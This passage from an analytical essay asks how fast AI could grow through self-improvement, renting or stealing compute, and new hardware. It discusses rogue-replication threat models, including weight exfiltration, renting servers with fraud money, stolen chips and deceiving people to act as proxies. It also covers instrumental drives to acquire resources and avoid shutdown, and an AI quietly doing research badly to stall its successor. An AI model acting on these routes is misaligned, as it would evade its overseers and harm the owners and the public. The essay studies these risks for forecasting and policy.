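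Growth could also stop at a ceiling well below perfect intelligence. Ord lists limits on what even an ideal reasoner can work out, and on what it can do with a given amount of energy and matter. Silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible hardware and software. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, and the AI that starts the process may have flaws that its successors inherit. If growth stops at one of these lower ceilings, AI could be far more capable than people or only somewhat more so.

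Ord finds the following course plausible, given both a minimum generation time and a ceiling. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. If each generation doubles efficiency and the shortest possible generation is a month, for example, efficiency grows by a factor of 4,096 a year. Finally, growth slows as the software approaches its ceiling.

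Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. Higher efficiency means more copies of the same AI researcher, and a thousand copies are not equivalent to one researcher who is a thousand times better. He treats the equation as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors smarter whenever that was more useful.

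### A reproduction number for research

Jones's equation keeps β constant, so research gets harder at the same steady rate forever. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the difficulty change, and finds that self-amplifying progress can start and later end. Mikhail Burtsev's measure works like the R0 of an epidemic. It compares how much further improvement each improvement causes with how much harder the next one becomes:

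R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research if a lab can make full use of it. χ is the share of this gain that reaches the next model after the lab's evaluations, security checks, human review and training runs. σ is how much the improvement lowers the productivity of later research by using up easy discoveries. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6 percent more productive, but only half of this gain reaches the next model, and the improvement also makes further progress 2 percent harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, and gains grow from one cycle to the next. If the improvement makes further progress 4 percent harder instead, R is 0.75 and gains shrink with each cycle.

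In Jones's equation with AI researchers, the gain that gets through is λ and the hardening is β, so R is λ/β. Burtsev's version is more general because all three quantities can change as AI improves. The important change is in the hardening, σ. Burtsev assumes that any approach to AI, such as today's neural networks, has a limit. He sets σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is how far AI has come towards that limit, from 0 today to 1 at the limit. Hardening is 2 today, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four-fifths of the way. It grows without bound as x approaches 1, so R must eventually fall below 1 however large the recursive gain is.

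Burtsev calculated how long AI would take to reach two points on this scale: 0.5, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 0.8, which he calls superintelligence. He set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years to match surveys of experts, and assumed that improvements take half a year to affect later research.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
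|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 6, R falls below 1 about two-thirds of the way to the limit, after AGI but before superintelligence. AI still reaches superintelligence less than three years after AGI, because the progress made before R fell below 1 isn't lost. Even a gain of 0.5, which never brings R close to 1, makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. So AI research can progress quickly even when R is below 1.

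More chips or researchers speed up every row of the table without changing R, as with C in the growth equation. Burtsev also models exchanges between laboratories and shortages of infrastructure. The delay between generations also sets a limit. If R is 2 and the loop takes half a year, an extra gain can at most double every half-year, no matter how much research a lab does in between. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another round of amplification. None of the values of a in the table comes from data, and Burtsev says the dates are not forecasts.

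Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure a closely related threshold. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Between February 2025 and the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of that period. If their report is accurate and AI made no difference at the start, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The feedback loop would then be about 0.6 times as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

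This result is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the 15 percent threshold assumes that software efficiency triples every year. If it grows tenfold instead, which is another estimate they list, and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop would already be strong enough. They also think the benefit per point has been rising.

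### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If progress depends on experiments, a million AI researchers with only enough chips for the experiments of a hundred may make little more progress than the hundred would. The growth equation omits this limit because labour is the only research input it includes.

Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let C now be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and s the elasticity, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If both have equal weight,

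research output = [½C^((s−1)/s) + ½L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).

With s = 0.5, the exponent (s − 1)/s is −1, and the formula simplifies to

research output = 2CL/(C + L).

Start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. If labour increases without limit while compute stays at 1, output approaches 2 and never passes it. Unlimited AI labour on fixed compute therefore at most doubles research output. With higher elasticities the result is very different. (For s = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, economists use √(CL).)

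| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity is above 1, research output has no limit, and software progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, research output has a limit, and progress can accelerate forever only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

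But an elasticity s just below 1 still allows a lot of growth. With equal weights, the limit on output is 16 times the starting level if s is 0.8, and 512 times if s is 0.9. So we need to know how tight a bottleneck compute is, not just that it is one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute from 2014 to 2024. They tested two versions of the model on the resulting 27 observations.

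In the simpler version of the model, research uses labour and raw compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily and a software explosion looks possible. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. Each experiment needs more compute as those models grow, so a company can have far more compute without being able to run more experiments. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

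So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the version that depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

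A better experimenter may also need fewer large experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu hold this benefit constant, but skilled AI researchers might increase it by designing better small tests or predicting which ideas are worth testing at all, though how much is unknown. AI researchers also need chips to run on, so on fixed hardware, using more chips for them leaves fewer for experiments.

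Fixed hardware creates another problem if the best new methods work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is its training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until the lab gets more compute. There is evidence that past software progress was much greater for large models than for small ones. This may be because labs expected to keep growing and looked for methods that suited large models. A lab with fixed hardware would have good reason to look for methods that don't need larger models, but nobody knows how many it would find.

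### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad makes the most detailed philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied.

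That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts decades of uninterrupted acceleration. It applies less strongly to the course Ord describes, in which a limited period of acceleration is followed by ordinary exponential growth. An AI could become very powerful during that period even if its growth never met Thorstad's definition of a singularity.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. New drug approvals per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the subject itself is difficult no matter who studies it.

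The growth equation already includes this effect as β, and Thorstad's own chip example suggests β can be small. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An eighteenfold fall in productivity over that period means each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as the equation assumes for AI software, progress would have accelerated. Software research may get harder faster than chip research did, and the estimates above don't rule that out, but falling productivity alone does not show that growth dies out.

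Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar effect to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to improve and is then held back by the rest. For example, if software already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, nobody can improve it more than twofold. This is a good argument against endless acceleration. But it gives little reason to expect AI to stay small without a figure for the part that can't be improved, because even a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would be a very large change.

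Thorstad's physical constraints are mostly about hardware, such as the heat in densely packed circuits, the rising cost of chip factories, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. They would slow an AI that needed better chips, but one that improved only its software could avoid them as long as that software could still be improved.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which few people would accept.

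Ord's answer for games is that Elo ratings, the usual measure of players' strength in chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither scale is more correct than the other. This answer doesn't apply to weather forecasts, whose accuracy is not measured on a logarithmic scale. Part of Thorstad's point also still holds, because we can't infer from an exponential rise in software efficiency how much more the AI can do.

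### What measurements from 2026 show

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of AI ability that rises exponentially. METR has one, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks of this kind.

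The same update also covered work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

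Evidence from inside the labs is mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

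Less than two months later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

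Both accounts can be true, since AI may do a large share of the research while the rate of progress stays the same if the work is also getting harder. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. But the October report is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgment in an interview. A quick series of releases also doesn't necessarily mean that AI's abilities are improving faster. Google's case is therefore better evidence that AI is useful in AI research than that it speeds up progress.

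The strongest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees there for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimates. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

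Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Thorstad criticised similar reasoning by the philosopher David Chalmers, who relied on a single moment in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, to predict how long rapid progress would last. Extrapolating from one year at one company has the same weakness. In Burtsev's scenarios, some periods of acceleration end early, and at the start these look the same as the ones that last.

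The implications of the doubling for fixed hardware are disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of compute. If so, the strictest bottleneck views are wrong, since an elasticity of 0.5 would allow a doubling only with unlimited labour. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, as it would with an elasticity of 0.8 or 0.9.

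But Anthropic's hardware was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour then makes progress 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute, which is separate.

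This weakens Davidson's argument too. If compute and labour both double, research output doubles at any elasticity, even 0.5. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the record of the leading labs provides little evidence about an AI limited to the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more informative experiment, in which a lab would give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. They admit that it would be expensive, but using AI researchers instead of people would make it cheaper.

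## How much of the world's existing computing power could an AI acquire?

An AI can also grow by getting more chips, most quickly by acquiring existing ones. How much it could grow this way depends on how many chips exist and how many it starts with.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

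By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), assuming chips take three months to install after sale. If installation takes six months, the figure falls to about 12 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, total sales would pass the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

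Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But the companies that own the chips often don't use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, while Google rents out many of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use.

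| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

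Together, these five used less than 40 percent of the computing power in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show, and to models for images, biology and robotics.

A single copy of a model needs far less. The minimum depends mostly on memory, because the chips have to hold all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model with 140 gigabytes free for work in progress. The stock running at the end of 2025 would fill two million such servers. Each server can work on many tasks at once, so two million copies could do the work of many more than two million agents.

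An AI that runs on one server could therefore grow two-millionfold by acquiring all existing chips, while one that already had all of OpenAI's chips could grow only about ninefold.

Even the whole stock has less computing power than all human brains combined, by these rough estimates. Sixteen million H100s perform at most about 3 × 10^22 operations a second. At the rough figure used earlier of 10^15 operations a second per brain, that equals about 32 million brains, or 0.4 percent of humanity. If a brain performs only a hundredth as many operations, it equals 3.2 billion brains, or 40 percent.

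### When the owner supplies more

A profitable AI can get more compute without breaking rules or wanting to grow, because its owner has a reason to buy more. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another.

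The owner of the new chips decides how to use them, and much of the compute goes to serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to run its products. Only the first half directly helps produce a better model, though revenue from the second half funds both.

If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chipmakers can produce new chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

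This kind of growth is already pushing up prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40 percent, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A developer can still outbid others for chips, but each further increase in its computing power costs more.

### When the AI pays its own way

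An AI might also earn money and rent chips for itself. Renting eight accelerators (chips designed for AI) at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year (8 × $2 × 8,760 hours). A copy of the AI that needs eight accelerators makes a profit only if it earns more than that. If each copy earns less, running more copies increases the loss.

Renting an AI chip now costs more than $2 an hour in most of the market. IntuitionLabs, which checks cloud companies' price lists, found in October 2026 that Lambda charged $3.99 an hour for each H100 in a server of eight, up from $2.99 in 2025. Amazon's ordinary rate was $6.88. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median hourly rent in November at $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for those released between 2020 and 2023.

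| Chips | Price per chip per hour | Eight chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median, released 2020 to 2023 | $1.60 | $112,000 |
| Lambda, H100, 2025 | $2.99 | $210,000 |
| Lambda, H100, October 2026 | $3.99 | $280,000 |
| Median, released since 2024 | $5.45 | $382,000 |
| Amazon, H100, October 2026 | $6.88 | $482,000 |

The rows differ in value for money. The cheapest group includes chips with less memory than an H100, and eight of those might not hold the model. The newest chips do more work per hour. Sarı's median price for the newest group has more than doubled since October 2024, but part of that rise may come from providers changing which chips they list.

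At Lambda's new price, a copy that earned $250,000 a year would go from a yearly profit of $40,000 to a loss of $30,000. But the server runs day and night, so its rent of $280,000 a year comes to only $32 an hour. If it can handle 20 paid tasks at once, each costs $1.60 an hour, less than almost any skilled person earns. An AI that can find and satisfy enough customers could easily cover the rent.

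How fast would it multiply? Let N be the number of servers it rents, w what each earns in a year and c the yearly rent. Let k be the money it needs in hand before another server begins to earn. If it reinvests all its profits, then

dN/dt = N(w − c)/k.

If w is $400,000, c is $280,000 and k is three months' rent, or $70,000, the number of servers doubles about every five months. Growing from one server to two million would take 21 doublings, or about eight and a half years.

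But pay (w) would fall and rent (c) would rise, because more AI workers would compete for the same customers and more tenants would compete for the same chips. Suppose that each time the total number of AI servers at work doubles, pay falls by 10 percent and rent rises by 5 percent.

| AI servers at work | Yearly pay per server | Yearly rent per server | Profit per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | $400,000 | $280,000 | $120,000 |
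| Twice as many | $360,000 | $294,000 | $66,000 |
| Four times as many | $324,000 | $308,700 | $15,300 |
| Eight times as many | $291,600 | $324,100 | −$32,500 |

Growth ends when the total number of servers, including everybody's, reaches about five times the starting number. A small AI could therefore stop after hardly growing at all, because other companies' AI had taken the work. Prices set this limit, since the chips still exist but renting them is no longer profitable.

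Better software could raise that capacity. If only the AI found a way to do twice as much work on each server, it would start at $800,000 per server. On the same assumptions, it could make a profit until there were about 110 times as many servers. If its competitors found the same improvement, they would use it to bid against the AI for customers and chips.

For the same reason, a runaway copy of a model that anyone can rent legally would have no advantage over the companies that rent it. It would also be at a disadvantage because it can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so it would need people to act for it, willingly or because it had deceived them.

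Renting all the world's AI chips, equivalent to 16 million H100s, would cost about $560 billion a year at Lambda's price, or half a percent of the world's economic output. An AI with that income could, on paper, rent them all while still being tiny compared with the world economy. In practice, owners keep many of their chips for their own products or have committed them to other customers for years to come, and they would charge far more for the last million than for the first.

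### When the AI takes compute without permission

An AI that steals computing power pays no rent, but it keeps the chips only until somebody notices. METR, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), saw no decisive barrier to a population of AI agents outside human control growing large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. That population would include agents on rented chips, perhaps paid for with money from fraud, so this is not an estimate of how much computing power an AI could steal.

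*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested many of the skills that such agents would need. The best model could usually complete the tasks in 15 of 20 groups if it had ten tries. Models could rent servers and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. The institute concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat. Models have improved greatly since then, so these failures are poor evidence about what newer ones can do.

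A more recent test covered only hacking. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues report that the attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers worked offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Reading files is much easier than controlling a data centre, so the test is better evidence that break-ins are becoming cheap than that an AI could hold on to large amounts of compute.

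Because ownership is concentrated, an AI with access to a few companies could reach an enormous number of chips. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. But its owner can cut the power. Owners also have a strong reason to look for missing capacity while customers are waiting for chips. One percent of the world's running AI chips would rent for about $5.6 billion a year at Lambda's price, and a company is very unlikely to overlook a loss of that size for long.

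A few stolen servers out of two million would be much easier to overlook. Theft would therefore help an AI most when the AI is very small, and might give it time to start earning money. Ordinary computers are more numerous and less well guarded, but few have enough memory for a large model, and the connections between them are slow. A worm like Slammer could run on them because it was tiny.

### Why an AI might want more

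In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered a reason why an AI would try to get resources that its owner has not given it. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with more compute, energy and money. With more chips, a chess program can search more moves, and a program that looks for new medicines can test more molecules. Neither has to value chips for their own sake. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. Avoiding being switched off is another intermediate goal, because a program has to be running to pursue its final goal.

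The argument concerns the benefits of more computing power, but an AI would also have to consider the risks of acquiring it. A program that breaks into a data centre to improve its chess might be found and shut down, and then it couldn't play at all. If it only has to win one game against a beginner, more chips are hardly worth any risk. The argument is strongest for an AI that has an open-ended goal and a good chance of success. A small AI that people can easily switch off usually doesn't have a good chance.

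Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turns these costs and benefits into an economic model. It assumes a "jungle" economy, in which nobody trades and the strong take what they want from the weak. People have strengths s from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources held by people of strength s. An AI that wants to make paperclips begins with no strength. It can reach strength y at a cost of c(y) and then take everything from everyone weaker, which leaves it with

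∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

A little more strength is worth gaining as long as f(y), the extra resources it brings, is greater than c′(y), its extra cost. If this holds at every level of strength, the AI has a reason to keep getting stronger until it has taken everything.

The AI also has to carry out each step using only what it has already taken. Suppose there are ten people, ordered from weakest to strongest. The first five have 1 unit of resources each, and the other five have 100 each. Overpowering the weakest person uses no resources, and overpowering each of the others uses 2 units. The AI takes 1 unit from the weakest person and then can't overpower the next. If it had been strong enough to overpower all ten, it could have taken 505 units and used only 18. So a small system can fail to grow even when growth would gain it far more than it used, which is the kind of reason that would support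 the argument from resources. A loan, a gift or a single lucky theft would be enough to get this AI past the obstacle.

Gans then gives a reason why even an AI with the resources to become stronger might choose not to. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI, have a different goal, and want more than the paperclip AI has, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI can foresee this and has the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI, so it never switches the specialist on.

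The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Without them, the AI in Gans's model gains power directly and takes everything. The assumptions also don't rule out a person switching on an AI that specialises in power, or an owner supplying chips because the AI is profitable.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib calls it debatable whether an AI would need specialised AIs and whether it would be unable to control them. He argues more broadly that a stronger successor threatens an AI in the same way that a stronger AI threatens people. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily help. If each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for steel and the successor wins.

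Salib argues that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of a successor with other goals, and to give a successor the right goals. An AI that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger might do so carelessly, while one that can already give a successor the right goals would face little danger. Salib thinks it likelier that an AI will understand the danger before it can prevent it, because people are in that position now. AIs might still improve themselves for fear that others will do it first, but he draws on game theory research to argue that they could agree to refrain more easily than people can.

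Salib predicts that AI progress will pause for a time around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition matters because companies, not their models, decide whether to train the next model, and they have kept training new ones as AI does more of the research. An AI's fear of its successor would slow progress only if the AI could refuse the work, or do it badly without anyone noticing.

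Salib's argument also concerns improvement more than resources, which he accepts are useful for almost any goal. An AI that was afraid to build a better successor could still rent more chips or run more copies at its own level. The copies would not be rivals if its goal were for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. Fear of a successor could therefore lead an AI to acquire more compute, as the safer way to become more capable.

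### Could anyone enforce a cap?

A government or an owner could try to keep an AI small by limiting the compute it uses. Because chips are concentrated, compute is easier to limit than most other things that software needs. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. An owner can also limit its own AI without any new law, but it gives up revenue if it keeps a profitable AI short of chips.

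Enforcing a cap from outside is harder. A limit on how many chips a company owns would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly rent their chips. A limit on use would require information from every company that rents chips to them, and OpenAI alone has used Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Public information is not enough to enforce such a limit. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its figures for China also leave out chips smuggled past American export controls, which a regulator would have to find.

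The effect of a cap also depends on the unit used. A cap on operations per second would miss improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Under a cap on raw compute, a developer that kept replacing its chips at the same pace could have run almost 1.8 times as many agents a year later. A cap on electricity would be easier to check, but it would still allow more computing over time, because leading chips have been getting about 40 percent more efficient each year.

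More efficient software would weaken any of these caps over time. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to keep effective compute constant. The next table shows how long efficiency gains would take to offset a cut in compute, using the range of gains that Cunningham and colleagues listed.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Time to offset a tenfold cut | Time to offset a hundredfold cut |
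|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

These times assume that the cap doesn't slow software research. That is reasonable if the cap applies to only one AI, because that AI can use methods that others have published. If the cap applies to everyone, research slows down too. In the growth equation with λ at 0.8, a tenfold cut in compute makes software progress about 6.3 times slower, so software that used to triple in efficiency every year would need about 13 years to make up for the cut, instead of two. A cap on everyone would stay effective much longer, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it, and each would have reason to suspect the other of hiding chips.

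## How fast could AI add chips, power stations and factories?

An AI that already had access to every chip in the world could get more only if somebody built them. New hardware depends on a long chain of industries, and a shortage in one can hold up all the others.

### From ore to a working data centre

The supply chain for AI chips starts with quartz. Furnaces turn it into crude silicon, refiners purify the silicon, and wafer makers grow it into large crystals and slice them into discs. A chip plant then builds circuits on each disc, layer by layer, using lithography machines that project patterns of light onto it. This step takes about three months or more for an advanced chip. Packaging plants cut up the disc and mount each processor beside stacks of fast memory. Server makers assemble the packages into racks, and builders install the racks in a hall with cooling, transformers and a power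 supply.

Most of the waiting times below come from IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency.

| Link in the chain | Wait |
|---|---|
| New chip plant | About 2 years |
| High-end memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 |
| Lithography machine for advanced chips | Usually more than a year |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
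| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |

These waits can overlap, because a developer can order transformers while the chip plant is still being built. Even when a new order for a gas turbine takes five years to fill, turbine makers are still delivering to customers who ordered earlier. Someone who suddenly wants many more turbines has to outbid those customers or wait for the makers to expand.

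Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and it delivered 44 of them in 2024. Chip packaging was a bottleneck in 2025, and memory became one soon after. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of fast memory takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. According to the IEA, analysts expect memory makers to produce enough for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, data centres for that many servers would cost $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

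Chip plants also need helium to cool their equipment, and no other gas cools it as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its facilities. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had been getting more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Manufacturers kept running on stocks and other suppliers, but their dependence on helium resembles that of NASA's lunar factory on a few light parts from Earth, without which it would have stopped expanding.

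### Electricity

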